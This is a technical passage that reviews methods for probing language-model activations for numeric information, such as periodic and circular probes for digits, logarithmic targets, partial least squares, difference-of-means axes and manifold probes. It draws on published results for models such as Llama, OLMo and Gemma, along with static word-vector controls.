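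The researcher can read the same code exactly by changing the target. One way is to use ridge regression to predict the cosine and sine, then convert each pair into an angle and the angle into a digit. Another is to score every candidate number m by how well its cosines and sines match the activation, which for a perfect code gives

score(m) = Σ cos(2π(n − m)/T), summed over the circles

For n = 347 and the three circles above, the candidate 347 scores 3, while 348, 357 and 447 all score about 2.81. Each score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so the code is linearly readable in this sense, even though a linear probe for n itself does badly.

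### Periodic probes on number tokens

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested this idea on Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. All of these models have a single token for each integer from 0 to 999. The researchers probed the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, so each model provided exactly 1,000 vectors. They compared four probes:

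| Probe | How it predicts the number |
|---|---|
| Linear | A weighted sum |
| Log-linear | The exponential of a weighted sum, minus 1 |
| Binary | The candidate whose binary digits best match the vector |
| Sine | The candidate whose sines and cosines best match the vector |

The binary and sinusoidal probes first project the vector down to 100 dimensions with learned weights. They can recognise a number that was missing from the training data because its binary digits or its sines and cosines are known in advance, whereas an ordinary classifier would have no weights for it. Kadlčík and colleagues used 20-fold cross-validation and counted a prediction as correct only if it gave the exact integer.

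The sine probe consistently beat the others and was nearly perfect on almost every model. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, it failed on only four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999), for an accuracy of 99.6%. The sine probe has far more weights than the linear probe, so the researchers checked whether it could succeed without any real structure in the vectors. Its accuracy was zero both on random Gaussian vectors and when they shuffled which embedding belonged to which number. The shuffling check is especially useful because it keeps the real embeddings and changes only their relation to the numbers.

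OLMo 2 32B was the exception. The sine probe did poorly on it and its embeddings showed little wave-like structure, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. It must store numbers in a usable form that the sine probe does not capture. A periodic probe therefore depends on numbers being encoded in a particular way, just as a linear probe does.

Kadlčík and colleagues say their result contradicts an earlier finding in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024). Zhu and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the base-2 logarithm of numbers in addition problems from the activations of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. R² was high at every layer, and an MLP probe had no clear advantage. But fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number at any layer, and Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models might either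 encode numbers imprecisely or use a stronger nonlinear code.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. The studies used different models and scored different things, and one probed input embeddings while the other probed the layers above them. For numbers from 0 to 999, a linear probe with an R² of 0.99 would typically be off by about 29 and would round to the right integer only about once in 70 attempts. A model can therefore have a direction that gives a number's rough size along with circles that give its exact value. The comparison also put the linear probes at a disadvantage, because Kadlčík and colleagues fitted them by least squares, with no mention of a penalty, to 950 vectors of at least 2,048 coordinates. Ridge regression might have had a better R², but it probably would not have come close to the sine probe's exact accuracy.

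### Periodic probes inside the model

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the test to the internal layers of six models and to numbers in ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking. They also designed a sine probe that learns the frequency, height and offset of each wave instead of using a fixed set. On numbers held out of training, both sine probes were over 80% accurate in all but two cases and over 90% accurate in most. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers.

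The training text mattered too. Probes trained on natural sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on natural sentences. A probe fitted on only one template may therefore work poorly on other text.

The same paper shows how an unsuitable tool can lead to a wrong conclusion about what a model stores. Numbers above 999 take several tokens, and Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the activation of the last token still held the earlier ones. The tuned lens, a general-purpose linear map from activations to word predictions, recovered number tokens from at most two positions back, with only about 50% accuracy. The sine probe recovered the token immediately before the last with 99% accuracy, although its accuracy also fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

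For the result of a calculation, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used a simpler circular probe. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sums such as "327+471" and predicted the first digit of its answer from the activation at the equals sign. Their probe has two weight vectors, which project the activation a onto a plane, and it reads the digit from the angle:

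digit = (10/2π) · atan2(w₁·a, w₂·a)

The function atan2 gives the angle of a point from its two coordinates. A linear probe with λ = 0.1 did badly at every layer. An MLP, the circular probe, and a logistic regression with one weight vector per digit all reached about 92% in the last few layers.

The linear probe could not place the ten digits in order along one line, but this does not show that the digit is hard to read linearly, because logistic regression is also a linear method. A circular arrangement of the digits would explain the failure, because a line can separate any one point on a circle from the other nine, but no projection onto a line puts all ten in order. Overfitting could also be the cause, since the linear probe had only 560 training examples for 2,304 coordinates and a weak penalty.

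Sun and colleagues also checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. An MLP could read the digits of the two inputs from layer 5 with accuracies of 88% to 100%, but the probes could read the sum accurately only in much later layers. If the probes had been adding the inputs, they should have been able to read the sum in early layers too.

A repeating pattern in the activations does not guarantee that a periodic probe will work. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly number embeddings repeat at each period and found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. Even the frequencies of number tokens in the training text had these peaks. They trained three models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and fitted logistic regressions to predict a number's remainder after division by 2 or 10. The table gives Cohen's kappa,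 which is 0 at chance and 100 for perfect classification.

| Model | Remainder after 2 | Remainder after 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent network) | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, yet the probe could not read the last digit from it. Fu and colleagues prove why this can happen. The peak depends only on how far apart the average vectors for the ten last digits are, but a classifier also needs numbers that share a last digit to stay close to their average. In the LSTM, these numbers were spread so widely along the directions separating the averages that the ten groups overlapped. No linear probe can beat chance without a peak, but a probe can still fail however large the peak is.

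### What a logarithm assumes

When the target is a logarithm, the probe is fitted to find a direction along which equal ratios are equal distances, so that 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. The fit also measures errors as ratios, so a 10% overestimate counts equally for a town of 10,000 people and a city of 10 million. With raw populations, those errors would be 1,000 and 1 million people, and the city would add a million times as much to the squared error as the town. The fit would then depend almost entirely on the largest places.

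A probe can get a high R² on a logarithmic scale by detecting only how many digits a number has. Zhu and colleagues used numbers of 2 to 10 digits, with 1,000 of each length. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, such a probe gets an R² of about 0.99. At the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions did form horizontal bands, one for each length, and they followed the true values closely only in later layers. The share of predictions within 1% is therefore much more informative here than R².

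Yuchi and colleagues also used ridge regression to predict the base-2 logarithms of numbers written either as decimals or in scientific notation. R² was high on synthetic prompts, with a median error of 2.3%, and lower on scientific papers, with a median error of 19%. A probe trained on decimals had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. A probe trained on both predicted both accurately. A single direction for size therefore works in both notations, but training a probe on only one notation does not recover it.

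A probe can fit the logarithms of numbers well even if the model does not space numbers logarithmically. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a ridge probe to the logarithms of 26 numbers and got an R² of 1.0 at every layer. With 4,096 coordinates and only 26 values to fit, a probe with a weak enough penalty would fit the raw numbers, or random ones, just as well.

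Cacioli therefore compared distances between activations, which requires no probe. In Llama-3-8B, differences in logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances at the best layers, and differences in raw value explained 14% to 32%. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better for durations from one second to one year and for lengths from one metre to 1,000 km. Over a narrow range, a logarithm is almost a straight line, so a linear probe for raw values can still do well on logarithmically spaced activations.

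Fitting a direction to the raw values of numbers can hide logarithmic spacing. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) projected activations for numbers near powers of ten onto a single line, using either principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores the numbers' values, or partial least squares (PLS), which uses them. The table shows the factor by which the gap between neighbouring powers of ten grows at each step. This factor would be 10 for linear spacing and 1 for logarithmic spacing.

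| Model | PCA | PLS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

PLS gave a larger factor than PCA for all six models, as one would expect if the raw target pulls the line towards raw spacing. The two methods used different layers in most cases, which may explain part of the gap. Even the PCA results need care, because larger numbers are longer. For random strings of letters grouped by length, Pythia-2.8B had a factor of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers.

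### Separating magnitude from value

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, split the target in two to handle a wide range of values. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers as text and predicted the number it would generate next, using the last token's activations from eight layers. One part of their probe classifies the order of magnitude, and another predicts the value divided by that power of ten. For 347, the targets are 2 and 3.47, since 347 = 3.47 × 10². The final prediction combines the three most likely magnitudes, weighted by their probabilities.

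The researchers compared this probe with an ordinary MLP on the same activations, for series with values between −1 and 1. They sampled the model's next number 100 times to estimate its mean and median. They also predicted the greedy output, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely token.

| Target | Split probe, squared error | MLP | MLP with log scaling | Reduction from split (%) |
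|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.0150 | 0.0255 | 0.0400 | 41 |
| Mean | 0.0061 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 | 33 |
| Median | 0.0058 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 42 |

Log scaling didn't really help, and it made the greedy predictions much worse. It is a poor fit for these targets because many are negative and others are close to zero, where tiny differences in value become large differences in logarithm. The split probe's advantage may come partly from its size, since it consists of two networks, each about as large as the MLP.

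### Years, populations and other facts about entities

The statistical case for logarithms also applies to populations, GDP and other skewed targets, because it depends on how errors are weighted, not on how the model stores the fact. But converting the predictions back to raw values introduces a bias. If the errors are symmetric on the logarithmic scale, the converted prediction estimates the median, which is below the mean for data skewed in this way. R² for the logarithm also can't be compared with R² for the raw value, because each measures a share of a different variance. To compare the two targets fairly, a researcher has to convert both sets of predictions to the same units.

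Years need a different treatment. For songs and films released between 1950 and 2020, the logarithm of the year is almost linear in the year, so using it makes practically no difference. Many historical figures from 1000 BC onwards have negative years, for which the logarithm is undefined. The logarithm of the number of years before the present avoids this, but using it assumes that a decade matters more in recent times than in antiquity. Some probes instead learn from the data which function of the date is linear in the model's activations.

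Longitude is a position on a circle, so two nearby places can have very different raw values. The capitals of Fiji (178° E) and Samoa (172° W) are about 10 degrees of longitude apart, but a probe for raw longitude has to predict values that differ by 350. Ridge regression can instead predict the sine and cosine of longitude, which change smoothly across the 180° meridian.

There is much less evidence that models store facts about entities on circles of several periods. The experiments with periodic probes used numerals, sums, number words, weekdays and months. Štefánik and colleagues left out one weekday or month at a time, and their probe identified six of the seven weekdays and 11 of the 12 months in all six models. It always missed the first item, even when they reversed the order, so the misses probably come from how the probe handles zero. These results may not extend to facts about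 entities, because the word "March" names a position in a cycle, whereas the name "Cleopatra" doesn't contain the year she died. The magnitude-factorised probe is also untested on such facts, since its targets were numbers the model was about to write.

Existing scores for dates can't show whether an activation contains the last digit of the year. Among years spread evenly over a millennium, that digit accounts for only 0.01% of the variance, so a ridge probe's R² would be practically the same with or without it. Researchers could test for the digit by fitting a circular probe for the last digit of the year of death, both at the end of the person's name and at the point where the model is about to write the year.

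## Probes that look for a few directions or a curve

A ridge probe for one target has one weight vector, so its predictions depend only on an activation's position along a single direction. Suppose a model spaces the years 1900 to 2000 evenly around half a circle, with activations (sin θ, cos θ) for angles θ from −90° to 90°. The years then lie on a curve in two dimensions, but a linear probe that uses only sin θ predicts the year with an R² of 0.99. Adding cos θ doesn't improve the fit, because it has the same value for years equally far from 1950, such as 1930 and 1970. A high R² therefore does not show that the years lie along a straight line, or how many dimensions they occupy.

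Real models show the same mismatch. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) probed three models for ordered features of text, such as the row and column numbers of a table, and linear probes read all of them accurately. In the middle and later layers, one principal component explained over 90% of the variance for column numbers, but row numbers needed one to four components, depending on the model.

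### Regression on principal components

A simple way to limit a probe to a few directions is to run the regression on only the k principal components along which the activations vary most. This sets the shrinkage factor to 1 for those k directions and 0 for the rest, whereas ridge regression lowers it gradually.

To check how much their results depended on memorisation, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on principal components of the activations, which left the probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. As they added components, R² rose more slowly than the rank correlation, which they attributed to the conversion into degrees and years.

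Part of the gap is arithmetic, though. When a least-squares probe has few inputs and many examples, its R² is close to the square of the ordinary correlation between predictions and true values, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an R² of about 0.25, and 0.7 gives about 0.49. If the rank correlation is about as high as the ordinary one, R² will be lower than both even when units are not a problem. Comparing R² with the squared rank correlation would show how much of the gap needs another explanation.

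Gurnee and Tegmark also noticed that the first several components mostly separated types of entity, which explains why the probe needed more than a few. Principal components are computed without using the target, so if latitude varied only along the fortieth component, the regression would need 40 components to predict a property that occupies one dimension. The number of components is therefore a poor measure of the property's dimension, but it shows how much of the activation a probe can do without. When Barenholtz reduced Llama-2-7B's 4,096 coordinates to 300 principal components, R² fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude, from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude, and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death.

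### Partial least squares on numeric properties

PLS uses the target to choose its directions. With the activations X and the target y both centred, it works as follows:

1. Compute the covariance of each coordinate with the target and use the result as the first direction, w₁ ∝ Xᵀy.
2. Find each item's position along that direction, t₁ = Xw₁.
3. Subtract from every column of X the part that t₁ predicts.
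4. Repeat the first three steps on what remains, to get t₂, t₃ and so on up to tₖ.
5. Predict y from t₁ to tₖ by OLS.

The number of components k controls regularization, as λ does in ridge regression. One component gives the covariance direction, and enough components give OLS.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) applied PLS to six properties from the database Wikidata. For each property, they took 1,000 popular entities and asked the model a question such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" They saved the activation at the name's last token, about 30% of the way through the layers. The table gives their results for Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 coordinates.

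| Property | Best R² | Components for best R² | Components for 95% of it | Components for 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Across the four models Heinzerling and Inui tested, PLS needed 2 to 17 components to reach its best score, while regression on principal components needed 50 to 100. Neither method found a predictive subspace when they shuffled the targets or replaced the activations with random vectors. They conclude that models encode numeric properties in far fewer dimensions than the earlier work with principal components suggested.

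Their target was the model's own numerical answer, which was not always the true value. The scores therefore measure how well the activation for a name predicts the model's later answer, and they are not directly comparable with Gurnee and Tegmark's. This makes the low score for elevation more interesting, because the model did answer those questions. It may work out elevations in later layers, or its answers may be partly guesses that depend on the rest of the prompt. The researchers chose the layer using birth years in the 7B model, so another layer might also work better for elevation.

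### What the number of components measures

The final PLS probe reads the property from a single direction, as a ridge probe does, however many components PLS used to find that direction.

In the two-feature example used earlier for ridge regression, OLS gives the low-variance feature ten times the weight of the high-variance one, while the covariance direction reverses that ratio. The first PLS component therefore explains only 51% of the variance that OLS explains, and PLS needs a second component to fit the target as well as OLS does, even though the target depends on only one direction.

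Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) explain in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* that the number of components needed to reach the OLS solution depends on how unevenly the inputs vary and how they covary with the target, and that later components can improve predictions without corresponding to separate causes. They also show that rotating the components within the space they span leaves the held-out predictions unchanged, so a good score for five components together is not evidence that any one of them has its own meaning.

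Different rules for choosing k can also disagree. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki predicted ratings of how pleasant words are from word embeddings. R² rose only from 0.601 with two components to 0.619 with three and 0.625 with four, so a rule favoring simple models would give k = 2. But in their significance test, the third and fourth components each improved predictions significantly (p ≈ 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹¹).

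The gap between 17 components and 50 also overstates how much simpler PLS is than principal-component regression, because PLS uses the target to choose each direction. Krämer and Sugiyama prove that if the largest principal component of the standardised inputs accounts for a share s of their variance, and s is at most one half, a single PLS component uses at least 1 + 1/s degrees of freedom, counting one for the constant. For s = 0.1, that is at least 11, while principal-component regression with one component uses 2. On their ozone data, PLS had a lower training error than principal-component regression with the same number of components, but the difference almost disappeared at equal degrees of freedom.

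Heinzerling and Inui caution that estimates for other language models suggest activations as a whole may vary in only about 10 dimensions to 70 dimensions. If Llama-2-7B's activations varied in only 10, finding latitude in a 10-dimensional subspace would be inevitable.

### Axes built from a few examples

Feuerstein and colleagues applied their difference-of-means method to time as well as to places, using K pairs of texts, each with an early and a late member:

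d = Σ (late − early)

score(c) = cosine of the angle between c and d

A text scores high if it resembles the late examples more than the early ones. The researchers evaluated the resulting order with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of 0.79 therefore means that about 90% of pairs are in the right order.

| Items to order | Embedding model | Seed pairs | Kendall's τ |
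|---|---|---|---|
| State of the Union speeches, 1988–2019 | voyage-lite-01 | 3 | 0.79 |
| State of the Union speeches, 1988–2019 | ada-002 | 3 | 0.59 |
| World places by latitude | text-embedding-004 | 2 | 0.615 |
| World places by longitude | text-embedding-004 | 2 | 0.795 |

These are high correlations for four or six labelled examples, but they depend on which examples the researcher chooses. With a single pair, the scores for speeches were highly unstable, and Feuerstein and colleagues recommend at least three pairs. They also repeated the test within each party, so that the early and late speeches would differ less in politics. Which model appeared to represent time better then depended on the speeches. For Republican presidents, voyage-lite-01 still scored higher than ada-002 (0.87 against 0.72), but for Democratic presidents ada-002 scored higher (0.80 against 0.71).

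For their most careful controls, they averaged the embeddings of all the articles that a newspaper's world section published each day from May 2020 to October 2025, then tried to put the days in order. They chose the seeds from the two ends of the period, at random but sorted into early and late, or at random without regard to date. Seeds from the two ends gave high correlations. With more seeds, the sorted random ones gave even higher correlations, which suggests that the signal runs through the whole period and not just its ends. The unsorted seeds did significantly worse.

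The average score for unsorted seeds tends towards zero, even if each axis follows the date closely. An axis from unsorted seeds is as likely to run backwards in time as forwards, so the positive and negative correlations cancel out. The spread of the scores over many random draws is therefore more informative than their mean.

Feuerstein and colleagues also found that a time axis works best close to its seeds. An axis built from nearby dates ordered a stretch of news better than one for the whole period, and axes built from past dates did not reliably order later ones. They attribute this to changes in what the news was about. Dates lying along a curve would have the same effect. In the half-circle example, an axis drawn from 1900 to 1950 orders every year up to 1975 correctly and puts later years in reverse order.

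*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found curvature of this kind in a model's estimate of the mean of a set of numbers in its prompt. Linear probes trained to recognise particular means, such as 300 or 400, worked for nearby values and got steadily worse for values further away. Averaging the probes for 300 and 400 gave a working probe for 350 with no further training. A family of local probes described the activations well, but no single direction worked across the whole range.

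For longitude, Feuerstein and colleagues tested whether the embeddings form a loop. They divided cities into three sections going east and measured how well an axis for each section ordered its cities. Kendall's τ was 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.848 from Tokyo to Manhattan. If longitude ran along a straight line from −180° to 180°, an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would put Los Angeles beyond Manhattan, so the high score for this section is evidence against a straight line. It is weaker evidence for a circle, since the same order could appear if each city's vector resembled those of its neighbours. The texts also included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", which reveals much of the order. A more direct test would check whether the three axes lie in one plane and turn steadily in the same direction.

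### How the comparison set changes an axis

A difference-of-means axis depends as much on the items a researcher subtracts as on the items of interest. The clearest demonstration is *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which looks for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models. Pain is an internal state rather than a fact about the world, but the same method applies to places and dates.

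They wrote 200 short texts, such as a description of a knife cutting a finger, each ending in "I feel:". Half described five kinds of pain. The other half were controls for fear, negative emotion, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral content. To find the pain direction, they subtracted the mean activation for all the controls from the mean for pain, then removed the principal components that explained half of the variance among the controls. For the other categories, such as fear, they subtracted only the mean for the neutral texts. The cosine similarity between the pain and fear directions averaged 0.12, which suggests that the two are nearly unrelated. The similarity rose to 0.58 when they subtracted the neutral mean for both pain and fear.

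A small example with invented activations produces almost the same change. In this example, texts about pain, fear, negative emotion and bad events all have one unit of the same general distress and one unit of something specific to their category. Neutral texts and texts about bodily sensations have neither. The table compares the example's cosine between pain and fear with the measured averages.

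| What the researcher subtracts | Example, pain and fear | Measured, pain and fear | Measured, pain and negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All controls from pain, neutral from the other | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neutral from both | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| All controls from both | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The activations in the example are the same in every row. Subtracting all the controls removes most of the shared distress from the pain direction, because three of the five control categories contain that distress. It also subtracts some of what is specific to fear. Comparing pain and fear with neutral texts keeps everything they have in common. The first method is useful for telling pain from other bad states, and the second for finding out how similar they are.

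Tagliabue and colleagues report all three versions and conclude that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion but also has a distinct part. The cosine of 0.12 alone would have supported a much stronger claim that pain is separate. Barenholtz found the same dependence on the comparison set in averaged static word embeddings, as expected from the algebra.

The problem also affects directions for world knowledge. A direction for France will probably be much closer to the direction for Germany if it is made by subtracting the average of all places rather than the average of European places, because subtracting the European average removes what European places have in common. Ridge regression with a yes-or-no target has the same weakness, since its weights separate the chosen class from whatever else is in the training set. Researchers can compare two cosines only if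 they built all the directions against the same baseline.

### Learning the function together with the weights

Ridge regression finds weights that predict a target chosen in advance. The Manifold Probe, from *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), instead searches for the functions of a date or location that a weighted sum can predict best. It assumes that an activation is the sum of a part that depends on the date or location and an unrelated part for everything else. The first part traces a curve as the date changes, or a sheet as the location changes.

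Let zᵢ be the date of item i and xᵢ its activation. The probe looks for a smooth function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

The first two terms are the ridge objective, with f(z) in place of a fixed target. The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. We require f to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training data, since otherwise f = 0 and w = 0 would give a perfect but useless fit. If f is fixed as the standardised year, the method reduces to ordinary ridge regression.

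Modell finds f and w by alternating between two regressions:

1. Hold f fixed and fit w by ridge regression, with f(z) as the target.
2. Hold w fixed and fit a smooth curve f through the predictions w·x as a function of the date, using a second penalised regression.
3. Rescale f to variance 1, and repeat until neither changes.

Modell proves that this procedure converges to the best overall solution under mild conditions. The penalties can be chosen again at each step using the usual criteria for ridge regression. After finding one function, the probe looks for another that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it finds no more functions that are predictable on test data. In the half-circle example, it could find both sin θ and cos θ, and so recover the second dimension that ridge regression misses.

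A final regression gives the shape of the curve. For each function fₖ, it finds the direction uₖ along which the activation changes as fₖ changes, which is the covariance of the activations with fₖ. The estimated curve is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

The weights w are used to read a function from an activation, and they have to cancel out other information that varies along with that function. The directions u describe how the activation changes.

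Modell tested the method on Llama-2-7B with two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, using half of each for training. After filtering, the datasets contained 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. The most predictable function of the release year was very close to the year itself at every layer, and its R² was almost the same as that of a ridge regression fitted directly to the year. The year is therefore close to the best target for ridge regression on this dataset.

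For US places, the most predictable function of location had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude. This can happen if, for example, a model separates the West Coast sharply from everywhere else but represents distances within each region imprecisely. Three functions were much more predictable than the rest at every layer, whereas a ridge probe fits only two coordinates. The pattern across layers was the same as Gurnee and Tegmark had found with ridge regression, with predictability rising through the first half of the model and then levelling off.

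Modell then rotated the functions with Varimax, which searches for combinations that are close to zero almost everywhere. Five functions of the date became features that roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.44. Many of the 32 functions of location became concentrated on single states. These results show that a weighted sum can roughly pick out a decade or a state, but not that the model has a separate unit for each one, because Varimax favours localised features and can produce them from smooth waves.

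Modell notes that the method assumes many more examples than coordinates, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models, and suggests reducing the activations to principal components when there are fewer. The places experiment had about 8,700 training examples for 4,096 coordinates, so its less predictable functions are less certain. The method also assumes that everything else about an item is unrelated to its date or location, which is only approximately true, since a place's type and fame vary with where it is. Modell, like Heinzerling and Inui, also shifts activations along the directions found to test whether the model's answers change.

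### Why text could produce curves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation for these shapes, based on how often words occur together. They start from static word embeddings, whose geometry they can calculate exactly. Training such embeddings amounts to finding the main eigenvectors of a table M with one row and one column for every word. Its entries are approximately

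Mᵢⱼ ≈ log [P(i and j together) / (P(i) P(j))]

An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than they would by chance. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words such as months, years or places, the entry depends only on how far apart the two are in time or space, so April and June would have the same entry as September and November. They find that this holds closely in Wikipedia text.

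With this symmetry, the eigenvectors for the months are waves. Multiplying M by a cosine wave adds up copies of the wave shifted equally far in both directions, and the result is the same wave at a different height. Each principal component of the embeddings therefore rises and falls as a sine or cosine of the position. If the association between words fades exponentially with distance, as exp(−distance/σ), a wave of frequency k has the amplitude

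a = √[2σ / (1 + σ²k²)]

Slow waves are therefore the largest. Months lie on a circle formed by the sine and cosine of the slowest wave. Years, which have a beginning and an end, lie on an open curve formed by the slow waves, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Places lie on a bent sheet formed by waves that run in two dimensions.

Linear probes can still recover coordinates from these curves because a straight line is itself a sum of waves. For positions x between −1 and 1,

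x = (2/π) [sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …]

If each sine wave is one component of the embedding, a linear probe only has to give the components these weights. Its error comes from the fast waves it leaves out. When the ends of the range join, as they do for months, the slowest sine wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, the first two give 0.76, and the first ten give 0.94. A range with two separate ends is easier to fit with few waves. If the association between years fades over half the span (σ = 1), the slowest wave rises over most of the range and gives an R² of 0.95 by itself.

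Karkada and colleagues prove, for ranges whose ends join up, that the share of variance that r components leave unexplained falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D) for large r, where D is the number of dimensions of the underlying space. Halving this bound takes twice as many components in one dimension and four times as many in two. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the error of a linear probe that reads years fell at about the predicted rate.

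The theory also suggests that a penalty first removes the information that distinguishes nearby places. The fast waves that carry this information have the least variance, so ridge regression shrinks them the most, and keeping only a few principal components of the activations drops them entirely. Barenholtz's results with 300 components fit this pattern. For latitude in Llama-2-7B, R² fell by only 0.02, but the correlation within countries fell from 0.35 to 0.29.

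These shapes do not depend on a few particular sentences. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the table, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to arrange the months. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

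The waves also appear in the activations of large language models, although the proofs cover only static word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found a circle for months, an open curve for years, and gradual variation across the map for US states. States match the theory less closely because they are unevenly spaced and their waves have no exact formula. Language models also adjust to context, which the theory does not describe. When the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month rather than the verb, the months moved closer to a circle from layer to layer.

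## Controls that give the same probe to word vectors

Static word embeddings already arrange years along curves and locations on sheets, so a ridge probe should be able to read dates and coordinates from them. As a control, researchers can keep the probe, names, targets and data split the same, but replace the language model's activation for each name with the average of the static vectors of its words. Static vectors involve no computation over the input, so the probe's score on them shows how much of the original result can come from word associations. Random-label controls instead keep the representation and change the targets.

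Using the same probe on word vectors means using the same probe family and the same rule for choosing λ. The value of λ can differ, because static vectors and activations differ in scale.

For some targets, the probe predicts almost nothing from static word vectors. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), ridge regression on static vectors had an R² of 0.03 for a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence and 0.01 for its position in the sentence. These properties change from one sentence to the next, so a fixed vector cannot contain them, but it could encode a city's latitude, which is always the same.

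### Maps from newspaper text

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether ordinary newspaper text contains a map of the United States. They took samples of three to five million words from three newspapers and followed these steps:

1. Count how often each word occurs in each paragraph, and compress the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word. This method is latent semantic analysis (LSA).
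2. Compute the cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of 50 large US cities.
3. Arrange the cities on a plane so that similar ones are close together.
4. Compare the result with the real map.

The compression matters because it lets LSA give Memphis and Nashville similar vectors when they occur with the same other words, even if they never appear in the same paragraph of a sample.

| Newspaper | Correlation with longitude | Correlation with latitude | Correlation of the whole map |
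|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The maps are crude, since even a correlation of 0.53 corresponds to only 28% of the variance. But hardly any of the match can come from fitting, because the first three steps do not use the real coordinates and the last fits only four numbers, which shift, rotate and rescale the whole map.

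Later studies of word vectors, including those by Gupta and colleagues and by Konkol and colleagues, used trained probes and got much better maps. Konkol and colleagues also gave their ridge probe random vectors, and its average error was 10,040 km, no better than placing cities at random. Among the real 300-dimensional vectors, LSA had the lowest error, and a version of Word2Vec based on grammatical relations had more than twice that error. A control with only one set of word vectors may therefore understate how well word associations can locate cities.

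### A comparison in which the probe picks the winner

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared Word2Vec, a widely used set of static vectors, with five early language models. They put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences such as "He lives in X", averaged each name's activations over the last four layers, and fitted lasso and MLP probes to predict the cities' coordinates. The table gives the average error in kilometres on held-out cities.

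| Representation | Lasso | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT, base | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT, large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa, base | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa, large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |

The larger BERT model beat the word vectors by 370 km with lasso but lost to them by 703 km with the MLP. Switching to the MLP improved Word2Vec and made all five language models worse.

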